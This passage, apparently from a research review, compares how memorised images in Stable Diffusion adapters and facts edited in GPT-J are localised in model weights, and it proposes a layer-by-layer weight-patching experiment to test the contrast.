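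Yu and colleagues created strong memorisation by training adapters on data that included 50 pictures repeated 50 times each. Memorisation fell to the original model's level when they kept only the components that scored at least as high as a random component. When they kept only the others, the copying remained and image quality dropped. They split the components in every layer, so a memorised picture may occupy identifiable directions and still be spread over many layers.

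The separation is incomplete in practice. On one dataset of cartoon characters, filtering reduced the SSCD score from 0.76 to 0.54, which still leaves considerable similarity. The method also applies only to what an adapter has added, and pictures that Stable Diffusion memorised in its original training may be arranged differently.

### Is the contrast visible in the weights?

A local edit can control the output in both kinds of model. Editing one MLP layer is enough to make GPT-J give a new answer, and editing one or a few layers is enough to change what Stable Diffusion draws for a painter's name. But neither result shows that the old content was stored in the edited layers, because editing almost any layer of GPT-J works, and an image generator can lose the link between a caption and a picture while still storing the picture.

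The remaining difference is how hard the content seems to be to remove. A single-layer edit can change a fact, whereas removing memorised pictures took fine-tuning of the whole network. But the standards of success were very different. Hase and colleagues scored edits on the original prompt, paraphrases and related subjects, while Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for any encoding that would bring a picture back. Pruning a few neurons had already worked for most pictures by the milder standard. The original fact might also survive an edit in GPT-J by the stricter one, especially as Hochman and colleagues found alternative recall paths for most facts in newer models.

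Experiments on weights give little support to the claim that facts are concentrated in language models while images are dispersed in diffusion denoisers, because none has compared the two on equal terms.

Weight patching could test whether knowledge is more localised in language models than in diffusion denoisers. Researchers could fine-tune a language model on one new fact and a denoiser on one new picture, then copy the changed weights back into the original models, one layer at a time and in increasingly large groups. If a few neighbouring layers were enough to reproduce the fact but the picture needed layers throughout the UNet, the contrast would hold for newly learned content. It might not hold for what the models learned in their original training, because fine-tuning may store new content differently.
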